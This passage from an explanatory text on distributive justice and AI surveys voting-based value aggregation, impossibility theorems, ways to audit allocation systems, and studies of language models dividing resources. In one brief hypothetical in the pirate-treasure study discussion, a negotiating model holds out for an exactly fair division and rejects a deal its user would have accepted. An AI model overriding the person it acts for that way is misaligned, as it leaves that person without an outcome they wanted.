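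Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but the referees did no better than the AI. In games where the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 4, 63.3 percent of voters preferred the AI's rule. The human referees had rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop policies and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt them.

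### Models that vote for people

An organisation that makes thousands of decisions can't hold a vote on each one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a substitute with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver donated food. Over a year, donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that receive food built models of their views about who should get a donation. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. In a ranking of 100 recipients, first place earns 99 points, second place 98, and so on down to zero. The system then recommends the highest-scoring recipients to a human dispatcher.

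*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants judged up to 100 pairs of options, and that their models then predicted such choices with about 90 percent accuracy. In a test on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the charity's dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions.

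*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied public judgments to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tie, somebody has to decide which patients get priority.

The researchers asked 100 people which features of patients should count, and then had 289 others choose between imaginary patients. These were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, and each participant judged every pair. A statistical model gave each profile i a score pᵢ, so that the chance of someone choosing i over j is

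pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient scored 0.236 with cancer, and 0.103 as a heavy drinker without cancer. Participants may have penalized heavy drinking more than cancer because they saw drinking as a choice, as a luck egalitarian might. The scores show how often people prefer one patient to another, so 1 against 0.236 means that about 81 percent would choose the healthy patient over the one with cancer, not that saving the healthy patient is four times as important.

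In simulations, the exchange matched about 62 percent of patients with or without the scores. Using the scores to break ties made the most favoured patients nearly twice as likely to get a match as the least favoured. Almost all of this change affected patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match. Evenly spaced scores that ranked patients in the same order gave nearly the same results, so the exact weights mattered little here, unlike in the lung score. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. The online participants may not have represented the public, and nobody had told them the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

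### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in society. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel proposed choosing principles for AI the same way. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants.

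Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really computer-controlled. Each player had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. One group chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

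In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. In the next three, they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. If half of the control group made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.2 would mean that 69 percent did so behind the veil. In the fifth study, participants saw the same outcomes, but with the options labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no statistically significant effect. People may need a description in words before they think about the choice in moral terms.

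The researchers then moved participants to new fields and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off but would now lose by doing so. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of the control group. The second choice was hypothetical, so no one actually lost anything by keeping the first.

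The studies offered participants only two principles. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups preferred a guaranteed minimum to maximin, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles like this one for AI.

In the running case, a person who is equally likely to turn out to be Ana, Ben or Chloe would get 120 coins on average under every rule. If they care only about their own money and don't mind risk, they have no reason to prefer one rule over another. If they dislike risk, they should choose equal final holdings, which guarantee them 130 coins, including any they did not invest. That rule doesn't reward effort or sacrifice, so desert affects the choice only if people care about it for its own sake.

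### Public input to written principles

Developers of language models also ask the public for principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked with Anthropic to ask 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and the participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive proposals, which left 275 statements, and trained a model on the most widely accepted ones. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

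To prevent a large group from outvoting a small one, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 95 percent of a group of 700 support a statement, but only 20 percent of a group of 300 do. Overall support is 72.5 percent, but the statement scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and would fail, because the cut-off was about 0.72. A statement that 86 percent of each group support would score 0.74 and pass.

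Two statements close to the subject of distributive justice failed for lack of consensus. One put the common good before individual rights, and the other put individual liberty before collective welfare. A system that divides 360 coins needs a principle on this question, although a chatbot can work without one. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between the principles that passed.

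*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The score does give each of the two groups something close to a veto, but it can't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

OpenAI, a larger developer, has since sought public input on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI consulted the public but kept the decision, adopting some changes, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

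### Majorities and minorities

In the running case, Ben and Chloe both do best under the relative-investment rule, which gives them 144 coins each. If all three vote in their own interest, that rule beats every other by two votes to one, and Ana gets 72 of the 180 coins she produced. If Ben and Chloe could propose any division, they could outvote Ana and take 180 each, leaving her nothing. Voters often do look after themselves, as in DeepMind's experiment, where players' beliefs about which rule would benefit them predicted their votes far better than their beliefs about which was fairer.

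If the three had to invest again, Ben and Chloe would have a reason to show restraint, because otherwise Ana would keep her coins and leave them only 180 to share. The rule trained on rational players failed for much the same reason. But being able to withhold a contribution protects only people whose contributions the majority needs, which excludes a job seeker who is too ill to work.

Koster and colleagues point out that the poor outnumbered the rich in their unequal games, so majority rule tended to help the disadvantaged. Majority rule can harm the disadvantaged when they are a minority, as disabled applicants for housing may be. The researchers suggest that designers could add constraints to protect minorities, as laws do. With a guaranteed minimum of 100 coins, for example, the worst division for Ana that Ben and Chloe could choose is 100, 130 and 130, which happens to leave all three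 with equal final holdings. The minimum has to come from a court, a constitution or an earlier agreement, because Ben and Chloe could otherwise vote to abolish it.

Another remedy is to divide influence over the result in proportion to votes. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process in which citizens help design a rule for funding projects. It builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly pay for them. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want only road repairs and 40 want only parks. A simple majority could spend an entire €100,000 budget on roads, but under equal shares, the park supporters control €40,000 of it. Afterwards, participants get a receipt showing how their part was spent.

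A third of the 360 coins could likewise be divided by Ana's preferred rule and two-thirds by the rule that Ben and Chloe prefer. Ana would then get 108 coins, Ben 136 and Chloe 116.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings has a defect once there are at least three options and two voters. No method can meet all of these conditions:

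- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings the voters have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

The Borda rule breaks the condition that the choice between two options should not depend on a third. Suppose three stakeholders in a food charity rank three pantries in the order A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If C closes, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

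Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking at all, as in the moral parliament. The same thing happens if Ana, Ben and Chloe may propose any division of the coins:

| Division | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who prefers it to the division in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-investment rule | 72 | 144 | 144 | |
| Chloe's proposal | 100 | 100 | 160 | Ana and Chloe |
| Ben's proposal | 130 | 130 | 100 | Ana and Ben |
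| Relative-investment rule again | 72 | 144 | 144 | Ben and Chloe |

When three selfish voters divide a fixed sum by majority rule, two of them can always gain by replacing any division with another. A vote settles the matter only if something limits the options, so whoever chooses the options has a great deal of power.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two rules, which is what DeepMind's players had. Votes among more rules can still avoid cycles, and Koster and colleagues found none when simulated players compared their larger set. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the strength of people's preferences, but those methods need a way to compare how strongly Ana and Ben feel, which is as difficult as comparing stakes between moral theories.

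### Manipulation

Voters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the three use the Borda rule to choose among the five rules in the running case. If they rank the rules honestly by what they would receive, the relative-investment rule wins with 8 points and the investment rule comes second with 7. Ana's real favourite, the product rule, has no chance. If she ranks the investment rule first instead, it also gets 8 points, and a random tie-break gives her an even chance of 135 coins. Under proportional division, she can also raise her share from 108 to 168 coins by claiming to favour a rule that gives her all 360.

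Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a voting method can choose any of three or more options, doesn't use chance and gives no single voter control of the result, somebody will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. DeepMind avoided this by offering two rules and giving each a chance of being played equal to its share of the votes, so a player could only lose by voting for the rule they liked less. With this method, the less popular rule sometimes wins.

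Learned models don't remove the incentive to mislead either. A charity that wants more food could misstate its views during training, and the model would then apply those misstated views in every later decision.

### Who gets a vote

Someone has to decide who is affected before anyone votes. An employment agency's rule affects job seekers, but also the employers who hire them and the taxpayers who fund the training. At 412 Food Rescue, the organisations that receive food took part, but the people who eat it were not a separate group. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because their answers had caused problems in a pilot, and OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that input from affected communities directs technology towards problems they actually have.

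Deciding how much each vote counts can settle the dispute about distribution in advance. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that, in an AI system assembled from models that different people contribute, the models could vote by the Borda rule, perhaps with more weight for larger contributions, but it does not implement this. If votes in the running case were proportional to the coins each person produced, Ana would have half of them and could block any rule she disliked. If votes were proportional to the coins invested, Ben and Chloe would together have 62.5 percent and could outvote her.

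People may also stop taking part. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations produce no tangible result.

### Whether popularity shows justice

A vote for the relative-investment rule, like a survey, can't show that the rule is just. Ben and Chloe may have supported it only because it paid them the most. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices* uses the example of school assignment to argue that relying on individual preferences may even hinder distributive justice. For instance, a parent ranking five poor schools can't ask for a good one.

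Supporters of voting can reply that it is meant to make a rule legitimate, and that people who disagree about justice still need a decision they can all accept. Ana has some reason to accept a rule she voted against if she had an equal say, her basic claims were protected and she can try to change the rule later. This reply applies better to a public agency than to a company that asks for opinions and then decides for itself.

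When voters don't stand to gain, their votes are better evidence of what they think is just. In the second veil study, most people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice even when it no longer favoured them, compared with only 29 percent of those who had chosen the largest total harvest.

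## Testing whether a system follows the rule it was given

The finished software may not follow the rule that a legislature, voters or a designer chose. A programmer can mistranslate the rule, a prediction can be wrong, and applicants can change their behaviour once they know what counts.

### Changing one fact at a time

The most direct test is to change one fact about a person and run the system again. If that fact is irrelevant under the theory behind the rule, everyone's share should stay the same; otherwise, the shares should change by the amount the rule states.

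Suppose a tester checks the relative-investment rule by cutting Ana's multiplier from 6 to 4. Ana now produces 120 coins instead of 180, so the total falls from 360 to 300. The rule treats the multiplier as luck, so Ana should still get 20 percent of the total, and Ben and Chloe 40 percent each. Ana's share therefore falls from 72 coins to 60, and Ben's and Chloe's from 144 each to 120. If Ana's percentage also fell, the system would be penalising her for bad luck.

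The table shows what Ana's share should be after this change and two others:

| Change | Product rule | Investment rule | Relative-investment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Her multiplier falls from 6 to 4 | 40% | 37.5% | 20% |
| She inherits 30 coins instead of 60 and still invests 30 | 50% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| She invests 45 coins instead of 30 | 60% | 47.4% | 27.3% |

Changing the inheritance distinguishes the investment rule from the relative-investment rule, but cutting the multiplier doesn't, because neither rule depends on the multiplier. An auditor who can't see the code could use several such changes to work out which of these rules a system follows.

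The tester has to say beforehand which quantity should stay the same. If the system equalises final holdings, cutting Ana's multiplier leaves all three with 110 coins each instead of 130. Their holdings are still equal, but Ana's share of the newly produced coins falls from 27.8 to 26.7 percent, because her 30 spare coins are now a larger part of what she holds.

Systems that learn from data are harder to test this way. Changing an applicant's recorded family wealth may have no effect if her school and address still reveal it. The tester then has to change those too, which requires a causal model, as counterfactual fairness does. A system with cut-offs may also not respond to a small change in a relevant fact but respond sharply to a slightly larger one, so it helps to test changes of several sizes.

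### Who bears the errors

A system can pass all these tests and still treat people unjustly, because some of the facts it uses are predictions, which may be wrong. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that no real system fulfils a theory of justice perfectly, so a designer needs a standard for imperfect ones. They propose checking how close the system comes to the ideal for individuals, and then whether the remaining deviations affect some groups unfairly. In their view, group fairness metrics measure only how the deviations are distributed across groups.

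A system can pass either check and fail the other. In one of their examples, every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority. The grades as a whole are nearly equal, yet all the mistakes hurt the same group. In another, a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. The coin favours no group, but the clerk refuses many people who would repay.

The right way to measure deviations depends on the theory. Suppose everyone needs 100 coins. In one group of 100 people, 95 have 101 coins and five have 20, so the average is just under 97. In another group of 100, 95 have 99 coins and five have 200, so the average is just over 104. A test that compared each group's average with the 100-coin threshold would pass the second group, where almost everyone falls short. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold.

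For maximin, they suggest looking at the worst-off 5 percent of people, since the single worst-off person may be an outlier. They imagine six workers, three of them from a marginalised group, who earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. Under maximin, a workplace where these three earn the lowest wages is as good as one where the two groups alternate up the scale, because the lowest wage is €10 in both. Someone who cares about the worst-off should still prefer the second workplace if the difference comes from unequal opportunities.

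The two checks can conflict. One system might leave the worst-off 5 percent with more, while another spreads disadvantage more evenly between groups. The designer could rule out systems with too large a gap between groups and then choose the remaining system that best fits the theory. This resembles the strict order in which Rawls ranks his principles, but deciding how large a gap to allow is still a moral decision.

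Los Angeles's homelessness authority must match people to housing by vulnerability. It used to rank them by their scores, from 0 to 17, on a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that the community and researchers found that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the scores did not capture vulnerability accurately. Ranking by score could therefore place non-White clients below equally vulnerable White clients. The authority has adopted a revised questionnaire and now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not to rank people. A biased score does less harm this way, but it can still exclude people near the cut-off.

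### When people adapt to the rule

People sometimes react to a rule as its designer hoped. Under the relative-investment rule, Ana could invest all 60 of her coins. If her multiplier stayed at 6, the three would produce 540 coins and receive 180 each, so everyone would gain.

Other reactions defeat the purpose of the rule. If Ana hides half her inheritance, the system records that she invested everything she had and pays her 120 coins instead of 72. Ben and Chloe lose 24 coins each. Ana could also gain without lying, by giving 30 coins to a cousin before investing the other 30. She would then finish with 120 coins instead of 102. The system would still pass every test in the table, because it would be applying the rule correctly to facts that Ana had arranged.

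The risk is greater when applicants supply the facts themselves. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a thousand North American communities have used the VI-SPDAT, which relies on applicants' own answers to questions such as where they sleep and how long they have lacked stable housing. If word spreads that sleeping outdoors raises the score, people staying on a friend's sofa have a reason to say they sleep outdoors, and those who answer honestly fall behind.

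An agency can check whether people adapt to a rule by comparing applications from before and after it publishes the rule. A sudden cluster of applicants just below an income limit suggests that people are adjusting their incomes or their answers. The agency can also check a random sample of answers against other records. Simulations can reveal some problems before release, but only if the simulated people behave like real ones, which DeepMind's "rational" players did not.

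### Reasons and appeals

Keeping a rule secret makes it harder to exploit, but it also prevents people from noticing mistakes. A useful explanation gives a person the facts and the calculation behind the result. For example, Ana might learn that she gets 20 percent because she invested half her wealth while the others invested all of theirs. If she actually inherited 40 coins, she can see that the system recorded her wealth wrongly.

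The system's explanations need testing too. If the system attributes Ana's low share to her inheritance, changing the recorded inheritance should change her share. If the share stays the same, the explanation is false.

An appeal should let Ana correct the record with new evidence, which South Africa's grant rules did not allow. An agency can test its appeals process by entering a few applications with known errors and counting how many the process corrects. It can't estimate its error rate from real appeals alone, because many people who were wrongly refused never appeal. Ana may instead accept the record but object to the rule itself. That complaint should go to whoever adopted the rule, because a clerk who corrects records has no authority to change it.

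### Language models as allocators

If a language model is told only to divide something fairly, there is no stated rule to test it against. Researchers have instead compared such models with people, official rankings and formal definitions of fairness. Most of the models they tested are much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026.

The simplest test is to run the system twice on the same cases and compare the results. Pokharel and colleagues had two models rank real households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis, including 325 single adults and 698 families. They chose small models that could run on their own computers, to keep the data private. Each model compared a random sample of pairs, and an algorithm turned the answers into a ranking. When the researchers repeated the process, the correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means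 the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of the difference may come from sampling different pairs. The rankings also had almost no relationship to the official vulnerability scores.

The researchers gave larger models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households and asked which should get longer-term housing. These models usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again, but favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. When they saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, seven of the eight models favoured the household with better prospects. American homelessness services generally put the most vulnerable first, so an agency that adopted one of these models without giving it further instructions could reverse its policy.

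*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 150 people who judged their own shares of a pirate treasure. Each question involved four pirates and ten items that could not be split. In one, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives items worth $73. The share is "proportional" because it is more than a quarter of the total. The division is also "envy-free" if no pirate would prefer another's items to their own.

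Each model answered the same questions as the human participants, giving about 1,500 responses. The models agreed with the matched person between 55 and 67 percent of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagreed with each other. Agreement was highest when a share was very large or very small.

The models generally had stricter standards than people. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker condition, such as being envy-free if one item is ignored. Most models accepted them much less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. This strictness can be a problem because an exactly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist. A model negotiating for someone could hold out for an exactly fair division and reject a deal the person would have accepted.

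The wording of the question also mattered. People judged 73 percent of shares fair when asked whether the share was acceptable, but only 31 percent when asked whether they wanted to swap. Most models also judged fewer shares fair when asked about swapping, but DeepSeek-R1 went from 25 to 46 percent. In the reasoning that three of the models wrote out, questions about swapping mostly led them to consider their own gain, while questions about acceptability more often led them to apply a standard of fairness. A designer who rewords the question can therefore unintentionally change the rule the system applies.

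Han and colleagues then trained two models further on the human answers. One improved on some questions, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. The other became much less accurate on questions about swapping. They think the available data are too limited to teach a model the range of human views. Their study covers only judgments about one's own share, and none of its standards includes need or merit.

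Two other studies had models decide for other people. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 208 medical cases, each with two defensible options that represented different values, such as benefiting the patient, respecting the patient's wishes or allocating resources justly. Every model chose justice more often than any other value, in 57 to 70 percent of the cases where it was available. Most of those choices were classed as equal distribution rather than distribution by need.

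This result depends on how the researchers classified the options. They defined equality as a concern that very expensive therapies take a disproportionate share of limited budgets. But a model's refusal of a treatment costing $2 million a year may reflect the principle of helping more patients with the same money, which is closer to maximising total benefit than to equality. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether doctors would have chosen differently.

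The models' choices were strongly associated with who was making the decision. In cases that set the patient's wishes against another value, the odds that OpenAI's models would favour those wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the individual and committee decisions came from different cases, so other details may explain part of the gap. Presenting the same case with only the decision-maker changed would be a better test.

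Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. An earlier study had given ten of the problems to people, who minimised inequality in 30.7 percent of their answers. The models did so in 6.5 to 8.5 percent. But when given a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the most equal one. The same model can therefore seem to favour equality when it chooses from a list but ignore it when it has to work out a division itself.

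### Telling a model which theory to follow

Naming a theory in the instructions gives testers a rule to check, but the model may not follow it. Hosseini and Khanna told their models to aim for a particular kind of division. In one problem, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The instructions then call for different divisions:

- **Equal outcomes:** the first person gets the third good, the second person gets the first good, and nobody gets the remaining one. Each has 35.
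- **Maximin:** the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the other two. They have 45 and 65.
- **Greatest total:** the first person gets the first and third goods and the second person gets the second. They have 80 and 40.

The table shows how often each model complied, from its worst to its best result across four problems:

| Model | Equal outcomes | Maximin | Greatest total |
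|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3–37% | 23–71% | 27–88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0–12% | 38–87% | 85–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0–2% | 14–40% | 34–99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0–7% | 5–31% | 16–99% |

Part of the problem was calculation. The models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which tends to produce a high total but rarely an equal outcome. They also made errors comparing values, and some of their explanations did not match their stated aim. Newer models should solve such small problems more easily, so these figures are a poor guide to how well they would follow a rule.

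In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave models documents about a theory and had them divide hospital resources among eight patients while debating a second model. The utilitarian model scored lower than the prioritarian model on expected survival, the study's measure of utilitarian success (5.17 to 5.54). The prioritarian model also beat the Rawlsian one on how well the worst-served patient's needs were met (0.74 to 0.67).

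These scores don't cleanly measure compliance, because a model may have made concessions to its opponent. The measures are also crude. Any amount of a medicine counts as meeting a patient's need for it. The study measures libertarian success by how equally patients' needs are met, which Nozick would have rejected as a measure of justice.

A designer who has chosen a formula has little reason to let a language model calculate the shares. The model could extract facts from an application, such as how much Ana inherited and invested, and ordinary code could apply the formula. An auditor could then check the extracted facts and the calculation separately.

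### Whether a model can judge impartially

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) explores the more ambitious proposal of using the model as a judge because it has no position of its own to protect. Rawls's veil of ignorance requires people to set aside their own class, race and talents, which nobody can fully do. A language model has no class or race to set aside, and its training data contain the views of people in many positions, so Neuman suggests that it might offer a "view from everywhere".

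He also sets out the main objections. A model may average its sources, which are not a fair sample of humanity because wealthy, literate and English-speaking people produce more of the surviving text. It may repeat the outlook of universities, courts and newspapers. It may also sound balanced because developers rewarded that tone in training. Even a representative average would not settle what is just, any more than a survey would.

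A model without a personal stake can still be prejudiced, so Neuman proposes testing for impartiality. One test swaps the identities of the people in a case but keeps their circumstances the same. Another states the incomes, health and opportunities of invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, then replaces their names with familiar ethnic or religious ones. If the decision changes, the model is responding to the names. A third test makes a historically dominant group the poorest and checks whether the model still helps whoever is worst off.

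Passing these tests would show that the model treats groups consistently, but not that it applies the right theory. A model that always applied the product rule would pass the first two, and so would one that always divided equally, but Ana and Chloe would still disagree about which to use. So Neuman wants models to advise rather than decide, and thinks the people affected must be able to correct how a model represents them. He adds that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.
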